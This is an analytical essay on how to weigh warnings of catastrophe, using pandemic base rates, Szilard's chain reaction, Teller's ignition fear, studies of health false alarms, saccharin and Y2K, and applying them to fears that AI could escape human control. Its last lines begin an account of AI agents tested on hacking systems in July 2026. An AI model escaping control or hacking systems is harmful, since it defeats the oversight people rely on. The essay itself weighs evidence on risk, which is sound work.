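*Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* lists three flu pandemics in the twentieth century, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. Adding those of 1890 and 2009, and COVID-19, gives six in about 135 years, or a little over four per century. Suppose that the chance of a new pandemic is 4% every year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66, so the chance of at least one is about 34%. The answer varies with the assumed rate:

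| Pandemics per century | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 26% | 53% |
| 4 | 4% | 34% | 64% |
| 6 | 6% | 46% | 79% |

An expert who correctly puts the chance of a pandemic at 4% every year will see none in 96% of years and about two-thirds of decades. It takes 17 years for the chance of at least one pandemic to reach about 50%. If the chance is the same every year, a long gap does not make the next pandemic "due", although newspapers said in 2005 that one was, much as Kilbourne had in 1976.

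A quiet decade is therefore weak evidence against the expert. Suppose a sceptic thinks the chance is 1% a year. The probability of ten quiet years is 0.66 if the expert is right and 0.90 if the sceptic is right, a likelihood ratio of about 0.74. Someone who began by giving each an even chance would still give the expert a 42% chance of being right.

Bolder warnings are easier to test. Suppose an official had said in 1976 that a pandemic was 90% likely within five years. If that estimate were right, the chance of five years without a pandemic would have been only 10%, compared with 82% at the base rate of 4% a year. The winter of 1976–77 passed without a pandemic, which is only weak evidence against the advisers who had privately put the chance at 10%, but it refutes the rule that a new strain always brings a pandemic. Nabarro's remark in 2006 that there would be a pandemic "sooner or later"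 was true, but no number of years without one could have counted against it.

The chance of a pandemic also depends on its size. Of the six pandemics, only those of 1918 and COVID-19 killed more than 5 million people. Two in 135 years is about 1.5% a year, or 14% in a decade, less than half the chance of a pandemic of any size. Journalists and officials have often illustrated warnings of a pandemic with pictures of a much deadlier and less likely one. When the CDC announced the Fort Dix cases in February 1976, NBC showed photographs of people wearing masks in 1918.

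## The nuclear chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany for London after Hitler took power, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Nobody had ever seen one, whereas virologists who warn of pandemics can point to earlier ones. In 1945, American bombs that worked on his principle destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. People who expect superintelligence like to tell the story because it begins with Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, apparently ruling out any practical use of atomic energy.

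### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Physicists had known for thirty years that atoms hold enormous amounts of energy. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a suitable detonator. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in a 1913 novel, which Szilard read in 1932. But nobody knew how to release the energy in useful amounts.

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (MeV), many times the energy of the proton that caused it. But protons and nuclei both carry a positive charge and repel each other, so only about one proton in 100 million succeeded. For protons of 1 MeV, the energy released as a share of the energy spent was:

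17 / 100,000,000 ≈ 1 / 6,000,000

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford discussed such experiments at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. According to the report in The Times (reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23*, 2011), he said that anyone who looked to atoms for power "was talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version in which he was speaking only of "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge. A press cable in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) left out any such limit. Rutherford was right if he meant only the methods and knowledge of 1933, but badly wrong if he meant that atoms could never be a source of power.

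Historians disagree about what he meant. On the plainest reading, he was talking about proton beams, and Backreaction compares getting power from them to fuelling an engine with antimatter from a particle accelerator. He was more hopeful about neutrons, which have no charge and so enter a nucleus easily. In a January 1936 lecture, he said that they opened up "new possibilities", if someone could find a way to produce slow ones in quantity using little energy.

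The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford talked atomic energy down to postpone a terrible weapon. Around 1930 Rutherford did tell Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, though Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether he was serious. But he also told an old friend not to be alarmed, because if atoms could disintegrate in that way they would have done so long ago "on this ancient planet". He would have had little reason to tell a friend this if he were misleading only the public, although he may have become more worried later. Assuming that he meant what he said explains the speech well enough.

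### What Szilard had and what he lacked

Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper, and it irritated him. By his own account, he was crossing Southampton Row when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction, which would make it possible to produce power on an industrial scale and build atomic bombs. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes some doubt about whether Szilard had the idea the next day or a few days later.

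The reaction that eventually worked was fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus and the split releases more neutrons. The reaction's growth depends on the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, usually written *k*. One fission leads to *k* fissions in the next generation, *k*² in the one after that, and *k*ⁿ after *n* generations.

- If *k* = 0.9, the reaction dies out after an average of 10 fissions, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.
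- If *k* = 1, it continues at a steady rate, as in a power station.
- If *k* = 2, the 80th generation has 2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ fissions, about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

Each fission of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that bombs use, releases about 2.5 neutrons. Some escape through the surface, and atoms absorb others without splitting. For the reaction to grow, more than 40% of the neutrons (1/2.5) must cause another fission. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so a bomb needs a minimum mass.

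In 1933 Szilard did not know about fission, and he did not know which element to use. He applied for a British patent in June 1934 anyway. On his blog, Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein goes through what the patent proposed. Its main example was a pair of reactions involving carbon and beryllium:

¹²C + ²n → ¹³C + n

⁹Be + n → ⁸Be + ²n

The symbol ²n means a dineutron, two neutrons bound together. Nobody had observed one, and dineutrons turned out to be unstable. Even if they had been stable, each reaction would have led to only one more, so the chain could not have grown. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might release two separate neutrons. That would have allowed growth, but the reaction absorbs 1.67 MeV instead of releasing energy.

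An earlier draft named uranium and thorium as candidates, but Szilard removed the passage. He seems to have expected them to become radioactive in a new way and did not foresee that they would split. Wellerstein concludes that it was reasonable in 1934 to consider Szilard something of a crank, because his invention depended on a process that nobody knew existed. A reader of the blog objected that Rutherford had proposed dineutrons in 1920. That makes the idea less eccentric, but it was still not a basis for building anything.

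Others shared Szilard's hopes. The Russian physicist Lev Landau said in 1934 that a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons would solve the problem of obtaining atomic energy, and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions when he accepted a Nobel Prize in 1935. But those who expected success could not say how it would come, and Niels Bohr, who was as eminent as Rutherford, thought in January 1936 that practical atomic energy was becoming more remote as knowledge advanced.

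### The discovery of fission

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, fired neutrons at uranium and found barium, an element a little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner, a colleague who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had stretched and broken in two like a drop of liquid. Splitting a uranium nucleus released about 200 MeV, over ten times as much energy as splitting a lithium nucleus. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934, but thought it was making new, heavier elements.

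After news of nuclear fission spread in January 1939, other physicists soon thought of a chain reaction. Ord writes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all did so within about a week of one another. Szilard's head start of more than five years had given him little technical advantage, but he had already thought about what the discovery would mean.

Fermi, by then in New York, was less worried. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, another web supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, retells how Szilard took his concern to the physicist Isidor Rabi, who asked Fermi about it. Fermi first answered "Nuts!", then explained that he meant the possibility was remote, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if people may die of it. The supplement treats Fermi's reaction as a failure of expert intuition, but the bomb does not prove that his estimate was bad, because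 unlikely things sometimes happen. His mistake was thinking that a 10 percent chance of such a weapon called for no precautions, and he soon changed his mind.

### Grace's study of Szilard's efforts

In 2015 Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, examined whether Szilard had foreseen the danger and reduced it. She did the work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *New report* summarises her conclusions and says that nobody had separately vetted them. She credits Szilard with correctly predicting that a chain reaction could work, that a bomb based on one could be thousands of times as powerful as any then in use, and that such a weapon could be decisive in the conflict with Germany. His efforts to reduce the danger were less successful.

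The patent achieved almost nothing. British law let inventors assign weapons patents to the Crown and keep them secret, and the Patent Office did not publish this one until 1949. Grace could not establish whether Szilard wanted the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, but she thinks it did neither. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein says that Szilard hoped British officials would pay for research. They had little reason to, because he could not tell them what fuel to use.

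Szilard's campaign for secrecy went better at first. Early in 1939 he asked physicists not to publish work on chain reactions, and those in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted a majority vote against it. Szilard later said that both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and Szilard by assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

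Joliot-Curie refused to join Szilard's campaign. He published in Nature on 18 March and again on 22 April, when he reported that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. The figure was too high, but the true one is also large enough for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a project in the war office followed. Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but it fell far behind the American one for other reasons. Wellerstein adds that the campaign got physicists used to screening papers for security, a practice that grew into the secrecy of the wartime bomb project.

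Szilard's best-known effort is the letter that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939, warning President Franklin Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. Roosevelt responded by appointing an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but the committee only coordinated and paid for small experiments, and by 1941 the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to build during the war. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* nevertheless gives the usual account, that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb.

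A British committee found that the United States could build a bomb, and sent the Americans its findings, known as the MAUD report. Lyman Briggs, the American committee's chairman, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and persuaded leading Americans to act. By Ord's figures, the United States spent $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three, or 120 times as much. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come later if Einstein had never signed the letter.

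The episode doesn't fit well as an example of an ignored warning, because Szilard kept his patent secret and the letter was private, so the public had nothing to dismiss. In 1939 he stressed the danger of a German bomb, which Germany never built. He was right that nuclear bombs were possible, but his own side built them, partly because it feared a German one. A warning about a dangerous technology can therefore lead the people who act on it to race to build it.

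### Russell's analogy

Stuart Russell uses the story to answer people who doubt that anyone can build superintelligence. Russell (2014) told it in *Of myths and moonshine*, part of a debate on Edge.org, and the NZ Herald later reported him making the same comparison. The newspaper's version overstates what Szilard had achieved by the day after Rutherford's speech. He had worked out what would be needed if a suitable element existed, not "how to do it", and more than five years passed before anyone discovered fission.

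The episode does show that eminent experts can be wrong about what is feasible shortly before a breakthrough. Bohr is a better example than Rutherford because in 1936 he doubted nuclear energy in general, less than three years before chemists discovered fission. Ord infers that strong dismissals by prominent experts are much weaker evidence than people think. The speed of events after 1938 is a better reason for concern. Fermi's group had been producing fission for four years without noticing, and the bomb came less than seven years after the discovery. People who wait for the missing breakthrough before considering precautions may have little time left to take them.

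Many confident forecasts about atomic energy from the same decades failed, so it would be a mistake to conclude that technologies usually arrive when experts doubt them. In 1900 the chemist Henry Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles. In 1922 Francis Aston, a Nobel laureate, calculated that fusing the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. His physics was sound, but engineers are still trying to build a fusion power station. J. B. S. Haldane expected usable atomic energy to come only after people had travelled to the moon. People remember Szilard's idea at the traffic light better than any of these forecasts because he was right.

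The bomb's arrival also does not show that superintelligence would end in catastrophe. Anyone who believed that the bomb would work knew that it could destroy a city, but someone who accepts that superintelligence is possible still needs an argument that its makers would lose control of it.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She reports that critics often find the two technologies too different, because nuclear weapons have one military purpose and AI has uses across the economy. This is a serious objection to copying nuclear treaties, but it barely weakens Russell's point about how far to trust experts who say that something cannot be done.

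### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

During the war, the same physicists raised the possibility of another catastrophe, which turned out to be impossible. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, a Hungarian physicist working with Oppenheimer, noticed that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything yet seen on Earth. He thought the heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, or hydrogen nuclei in the oceans, and start a reaction that would spread around the world. Such a reaction can spread only if each patch that fuses heats its surroundings enough to ignite another before the heat escapes. This is the condition that *k* must exceed 1, with heat in place of neutrons.

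Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The group immediately did more calculations, which convinced Teller and the others that a runaway fire was impossible and had seemed possible only because Teller's assumptions were very cautious. They went ahead, and the first test, in July 1945, did not ignite the air.

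Leading physicists raised both Teller's warning and Szilard's, and each concerned a self-sustaining reaction that nobody had ever seen and that would have enormous consequences. Nobody could have told the two warnings apart by the standing of the people who raised them or by how fantastic they sounded. Physicists could tell which one was correct because each depended on a quantity they could measure or calculate. Uranium released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going, but burning air would lose heat too fast to keep burning.

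Ord is less satisfied with how the scientists handled the risk. Wartime secrecy prevented outsiders from checking the calculations, and the people who made them wanted the bomb to go ahead. He compares them to the calculations for Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing, and the explosion was three times as large as they had predicted. A proof of safety is only as reliable as the people who make it. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the ignition calculation contained a serious error, and a 10% chance that the air would ignite if it did. The risk of going ahead would then have been:

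0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

That is a high risk to take with everyone's life, even though the calculation put the chance at zero. Castle Bravo is an imperfect comparison, because an error of that size would have mattered in 1942 only if it exceeded the margin of safety. The test was also further evidence that the earlier group was right, since the explosion was more than 1,000 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima and did not ignite the atmosphere.

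## How often warnings are right, and how selection distorts the answer

People who recount Szilard's warning about a nuclear chain reaction usually leave out Teller's concern that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, because Szilard turned out to be right. A collection of stories chosen this way cannot show how often warnings come true. Suppose that experts have issued 1,000 warnings about new technologies, and a writer looks through them for seven that proved correct. The writer would find seven whether 500 of the warnings were correct or only 20.

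The case studies in the European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* suit a book about the harm caused by delay, but they cannot show how often early warnings are right. The editors picked topics on the advice of colleagues, an advisory board and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of health specialists. All the case studies in the 2001 volume concern hazards that governments heard about early and did little to prevent. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved needless, but received no suitable ones.

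A list of failed prophecies is also skewed, because it leaves out the warnings that proved right. To estimate a base rate, someone has to collect warnings before checking how they turned out, as Hausfather's team did with temperature projections.

### Mazur's 31 health warnings

For health hazards, the nearest thing to such a sample comes from Allan Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), which re-examined 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971. The cases came from a 1977 book on technological controversies by Edward Lawless. His team had found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public, and chose 45 of them for close study. The 31 health warnings concerned subjects such as fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, the sweetener cyclamate, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. Mazur, a sociologist and engineer,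 had thirty more years of research to draw on, and judged 18 of the warnings valid (58%) and 13 mistaken.

Even if the 31 cases were a random sample from a large number of similar warnings, they would be too few to show whether most such warnings are true, because the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 41% to 74%. Lawless's team did not choose the cases at random. They meant the 45 cases to be representative but followed no strict rules in choosing them, and they left out unsafe working conditions, which were the subject of many early warnings about asbestos and lead.

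They also started from news reports, so they missed any warning the press ignored. A reviewer quoted by Mazur's publisher pointed out that nobody has made a comparable study of warnings that got little attention and later proved true. Nobody has counted the obscure warnings that proved false either, so the share of all warnings that prove true could be higher or lower than 58%.

Mazur mainly wanted to know whether anything had distinguished the true warnings at the start. The best sign was the source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. The size of the likelihood ratio depends on how many warnings came from each source. If half came from scientists, and theirs were true exactly twice as often, the two shares would be about 77% and 39%.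 A warning from scientists would then have odds of 3.43 to 1 of being true, compared with 1.38 to 1 for the whole sample:

3.43 / 1.38 ≈ 2.5

This would be a useful clue, but far from decisive. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in *Resources*, a magazine from the book's publisher, describes two further results. Warnings that appeared on their own were true more often than those that appeared when the news was already full of health scares. Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were as likely to be true as those that got routine coverage.

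For AI, the result about publicity suggests that heavy news coverage is neither a reason to believe a warning nor a reason to suspect a panic. But with only 31 cases, a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Anyone who tests several possible signs on so few cases may also find one that works by luck. Mazur judged for himself which warnings had come true, and he acknowledged that experts could still legitimately disagree about some of them.

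The case of DDT shows that Mazur's signs can mislead. Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide in *Silent Spring* (1962), had some scientific training but was writing as a journalist. Her readers had recently heard about weedkiller on cranberries and about thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Both signs therefore counted against her, but she was right that DDT was harming wildlife.

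### Hansen and Tickner's 88 alleged false alarms

The study that counted the 1976 swine flu programme among four regulatory false positives started with complaints about regulation. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, set out to find cases in which a government had acted against a hazard that did not exist. They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive. Then they compared each claim with the latest reviews by international or national scientific bodies, or with journal articles if there were no such reviews. Hansen and Tickner later published the full list, which gives these totals:

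| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

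The 28 real risks include ozone depletion and global warming. By Hansen and Tickner's count, almost a third of the cases on these lists of false alarms were therefore true warnings. Acid rain is also among the 28, but whether that warning was right depends on what it claimed. A US government assessment in 1996 found damage to some sensitive mountain forests but no known harm to most others. This confirms a warning that acid rain could damage forests, but not one that it would destroy most of them.

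Only 4 of the 88 cases, or 4.5%, met the definition of a regulatory false positive, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of such mistakes is misplaced. Their definition requires that a government took action, so 4.5% is not the share of all warnings that are false. The definition excludes the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, for example, because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. Large studies found no link, and most of the original paper's authors later withdrew their support for the claim.

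The definition also requires "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Scientists can rarely show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. A warning with little evidence behind it can therefore stay among the 32 unsettled cases indefinitely.

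Leaving out the 13 cases about partial or competing risks, the share of false alarms depends heavily on how one treats the rest:

| What counts as a false alarm | False alarms | Real risks | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four regulatory false positives | 4 | 28 | 12.5% |
| Those and the unregulated alarms | 15 | 28 | 35% |
| Those and the unsettled cases | 47 | 28 | 63% |

The lower rows are deliberately harsh, since some of the unsettled risks may prove real and one of the "unregulated alarms" is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Even the correct row would not give the rate for warnings in general, because the researchers looked only at cases that somebody had already called a mistake. False alarms should be more common among those cases than among all warnings.

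In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox also disputes some of the 28 risks that the team called real, objecting that nobody had demonstrated any harm from them. He writes that the team sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements, and sometimes treated a statistical association as proof of cause. Using such criteria, the team could have labelled non-existent risks as real, which might explain why it found so few false positives. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false positives are rare.

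Hansen and Tickner took seven of their 88 cases at least partly from Mazur's book and accepted none of the seven as a regulatory false positive. They rated two as real risks, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate. The Resources review classes the cranberry scare as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner call it unsettled. Researchers can disagree about the same case even with decades of hindsight, so a base rate that depends on their verdicts can only be approximate.

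### Saccharin

Saccharin is the clearest of the four false positives about products, and regulators took more than twenty years to clear it. Americans had used the sweetener since about 1900. In the 1970s researchers fed large amounts of sodium saccharin to rats, and the males developed bladder tumours, with more tumours at higher doses. The Food and Drug Administration tried to ban saccharin in 1977. *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the public rebelled at the thought of losing diet drinks and that Congress blocked the ban. Products with saccharin had to carry a warning label, and in 1981 the government added saccharin to its list of suspected causes of cancer.

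Later research showed why the rats had fallen ill. *Lack of Genotoxic and Carcinogenic Potential for Nonsugar Sweeteners*, a review of animal studies, explains that saccharin is thought to bind to proteins in rat urine and help form abrasive crystals. The crystals damage the bladder lining, and the cells multiply to repair it, which gives tumours more chances to start. According to the National Toxicology Program's *Substances Delisted from the Report on Carcinogens*, this process requires several conditions at once, such as urine with very concentrated sodium and low acidity. Male rats also have unusually high levels of protein in their urine. Human urine is different enough that scientists do not expect this to happen in people.

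The doses were also far higher than people consume. Castle, Andreassen and colleagues (2024), in *Re‐evaluation of saccharin and its sodium, potassium and calcium salts*, report that earlier European advisers had found no tumours in rats at 500 milligrams of sodium saccharin per kilogram of body weight a day, which is equivalent to 380 milligrams of saccharin itself. By their highest estimate, heavy consumers in Europe take in about 7.8 milligrams per kilogram:

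380 / 7.8 ≈ 49

So even the vulnerable species developed no tumours at a dose about 49 times what heavy consumers get. The same European Food Safety Authority panel raised the acceptable daily intake from 3.8 to 9 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

Studies of people had also found little evidence that saccharin caused bladder cancer. Saccharin use grew from the 1940s, but there was no clear matching rise in bladder cancer once researchers allowed for smoking, and diabetics, who presumably consumed more saccharin, had no higher risk than other people. But some studies could not rule out a small added risk for heavy users, and the National Toxicology Program admitted that nobody could be absolutely certain that saccharin was harmless.

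Some scientists still thought the evidence too weak to take saccharin off the list. The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* reports that the program's scientific advisers voted 4 to 3 against removing it in 1997. Michael Jacobson, the center's director, argued that the best study in humans, from 1980, had linked artificial sweeteners to bladder cancer. The government removed saccharin anyway in 2000, and President Clinton signed a law ending the warning labels later that year. KUNC's *Saccharin Sweet Now Comes Without Hazardous Baggage* (2010) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency took another ten years to stop treating saccharin as hazardous waste.

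The warning about saccharin was wrong, but the original precaution was still reasonable. Kenneth Olden, who headed the institute that removed it from the list, still called the listing "a prudent, protective step", and Hansen and Tickner agree that regulators in 1977 could not have known that the tumours were peculiar to rats. The case also shows that Mazur's categories can be hard to apply. By his findings, the warning would be more credible because the evidence came from ordinary laboratory research, but less credible because the public heard about it mainly when officials proposed a ban.

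### Ehrlich's famines and the year-2000 bug

Paul Ehrlich's famine forecast is easier to score because he gave numbers and dates. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever emergency measures anyone took, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Famines in countries such as Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia killed many people in that decade, but far fewer than hundreds of millions. The world's death rate fell from about 13 per 1,000 people a year in the late 1960s to about 10 in the early 1980s.

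Ehrlich also wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with India who thought it would be self-sufficient in food by 1971. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970 as farmers planted new high-yielding varieties. Farmers were already planting these varieties before his book came out, so he could not credit his warning for the harvests.

Ehrlich was a biology professor at Stanford, but he was known for his research on butterflies. His warning reached the public through a popular book, as Carson's had. Someone who distrusted every warning that did not come from ordinary research would have been right to doubt Ehrlich, but would also have doubted Carson, whose warning was correct.

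The year-2000 computer problem is harder to score because the warning contained several claims. Programmers said that many systems would misread the year 2000 as 1900, and they were right. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. People also warned that firms would suffer serious disruption if they did not repair their software. That claim is hard to test because governments and firms did make repairs, spending at least $300 billion by common estimates. Some people even expected power grids and banks to collapse despite the repairs, which was a false alarm.

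Italy and Russia prepared much less for the Y2K bug than the United States or Britain and also had few serious failures, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. But they may have depended less on old software, or have benefited from vendors' repairs. Nobody has a model of the world's unrepaired software comparable to the "world avoided" models for the ozone layer, which start from known chemistry. A fair tally would count the bug as one true warning, one false alarm and one unknown, but lists of true and false warnings normally give each case only one verdict.

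Scoring warnings is harder still when the warner gave a probability. PrepareCenter's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note on disaster warnings, points out that a properly constructed warning is not proved wrong when the disaster does not happen. If experts warn of 100 events and correctly give each a 10% chance, about 90 will not happen, and a tally would show a 90% false-alarm rate even though the experts made no mistakes. When few warnings come true, the warners may therefore be unreliable, or they may be warning of dangers that are serious but unlikely.

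### What the experts' dismissal is worth

Mazur's count of 18 true warnings and 13 false ones can be a starting point for asking how much it matters that experts dismissed a warning. Mazur's figures do not show how often experts dismissed true warnings compared with false ones, so the percentages below are assumptions.

Suppose first that experts have some skill, and dismiss 40% of true warnings but 80% of false alarms. The ratio is 0.5, and the odds that a dismissed warning is true are:

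(18/13) × 0.5 = 9/13, a probability of 9/22, or about 41%

If experts instead dismiss 80% of both kinds, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 58%.

The starting share is also uncertain. The table repeats the calculation for the two ends of the confidence interval for Mazur's sample:

| Share of all warnings that are true | Share of dismissed warnings that are true, ratio 0.5 | The same, ratio 1 |
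|---|---|---|
| 41% | 26% | 41% |
| 58% | 41% | 58% |
| 74% | 59% | 74% |

Skilled experts lower the middle figure by 17 percentage points. In a sample of 31, chance could raise or lower it by about the same amount.

Dismissal is a sign that a warning is true only if the ratio is above 1. With a ratio of 2, the probability would rise to 36/49, or about 73%. But that ratio means that experts dismiss true warnings twice as often as false ones, so people would do better to believe the opposite of what the experts said.

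Multiplying this ratio by the one for warnings from scientists would also be a mistake without first checking that the two are independent. Experts probably dismiss warnings less often when they come from scientists at recognised institutions. If so, the two ratios partly reflect the same evidence, and multiplying them would count that evidence twice.

### Whether health hazards are the right sample

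The 58% is for warnings that something would harm people's health, and almost all of Mazur's cases concern products, pollutants or medical treatments. The base rate depends on the reference class. In a medical example from Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, a patient with a distinctive rash and a high fever is much more likely to have a disease than someone tested at random. Claims that a technology will kill everyone are also a narrower group than health warnings, but their base rate is probably lower.

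One reason is simple arithmetic. A technology that kills everyone also does serious harm, so extinction cannot be more likely than serious harm. Suppose that 58% were a fair estimate of the chance that AI will do serious harm of some kind. If 1 in 100 technologies that do serious harm went on to cause extinction, the chance of extinction would be:

0.58 × 0.01 ≈ 0.6%

If the share were 1 in 5, the chance would be about 12%. Studies of pesticides and sweeteners cannot show which of these shares is right, because none of those products could have killed everyone.

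A sample of only extinction warnings would not solve the problem, because of the anthropic shadow: nobody would survive to add a warning that came true. The sample would include Teller's fear about the atmosphere and the fears in 1999 and 2008 that new particle colliders might create black holes or exotic matter that would swallow the Earth. Physicists calculated that the colliders were safe, and both have run for years. The sample would also be small, and its best-known cases concern physics that researchers could calculate in advance. No one has a comparable calculation for how a superintelligent machine would behave.

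Health warnings are a better guide to how people judge hazards than to how likely extinction is. Lawless's cases show how scientists, officials, advocates and reporters reacted to claims they could not yet settle, and the same groups are now reacting to claims about AI. If Mazur's finding about publicity holds outside his sample, it should apply to AI as much as to food additives. His figure of 58% does not apply to AI in the same way, because it depends on which hazards were real, a matter of chemistry and biology.

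## Observed harm and extrapolated harm

The seven cases include warnings based on two kinds of evidence. Observed-harm evidence comes from injuries or damage that have already occurred. For example, asbestos workers were already ill when a factory inspector first warned about the dust. Extrapolated-harm evidence is theory, experiments or trends that point to a harm nobody has yet seen at the scale claimed. The warning that AI could escape human control depends on extrapolated-harm evidence, and critics often cite the lack of casualties as a reason to wait.

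| Hazard | First serious warning | What people had already seen | What the warners inferred | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Deane, 1898 | Workers with damaged lungs | The dust was the cause | Observed harm |
| Tobacco | Hospital studies, 1939–50 | Thousands of deaths from lung cancer | Smoking was the cause | Observed harm |
| Pandemics | Cheng's review of coronaviruses, 2007 | 774 deaths from SARS | Another such virus could emerge | Both |
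| Leaded gasoline | Clark, 1922; Henderson and Hamilton, 1925 | Lead poisoning in painters and factory workers | Small doses in exhaust would harm the public | Extrapolated from larger doses |
| Global warming | President Johnson's advisers, 1965 | Rising carbon dioxide | The climate would change | Extrapolated harm |
| Ozone layer | Molina and Rowland, 1974 | CFCs in the air, but no loss of ozone | The ozone layer would thin | Extrapolated harm |
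| Chain reaction | Szilard, 1933 | Nuclear reactions on a tiny scale | Someone could build atomic bombs | Extrapolated harm |

People remember these cases because the warnings came true, so the table can't show which kind of evidence is more reliable. But it does show that a warning can be sound before there are any victims. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on ozone and global warming. In both cases scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. Warnings that point to real victims can also be wrong. Parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for autism had children with a real condition, but large studies found no link to the vaccine.

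### What the successful extrapolations had in common

Other scientists could check Molina and Rowland's argument piece by piece. Balloon instruments detected chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere in 1976, nine years before the British team reported the ozone hole. Climate scientists could measure carbon dioxide, calculate how much heat it traps and test a model on the cooling that followed a volcanic eruption. Henderson's estimate of the lead in city air was far too high, but he built it from measurable quantities, so later surveys could correct it.

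Szilard is the exception. Nobody could test his idea until physicists counted the neutrons from fission in 1939, so people who ignored him before then had a fair reason.

A warning with a measurable mechanism can still be false, but people can check it and see where its extrapolation is weak. Physicists could calculate that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The prediction of an ice age depended on a fourfold increase in airborne particles that nobody had shown was coming. Ehrlich was right about population growth but wrongly assumed that harvests could not keep up. Both predictions failed at an assumed step, so it matters which steps of an AI warning anyone has measured.

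### The incidents of July 2026

Much of the recent evidence concerns AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Two incidents in July 2026 began as tests of how well these agents could hack computer systems.

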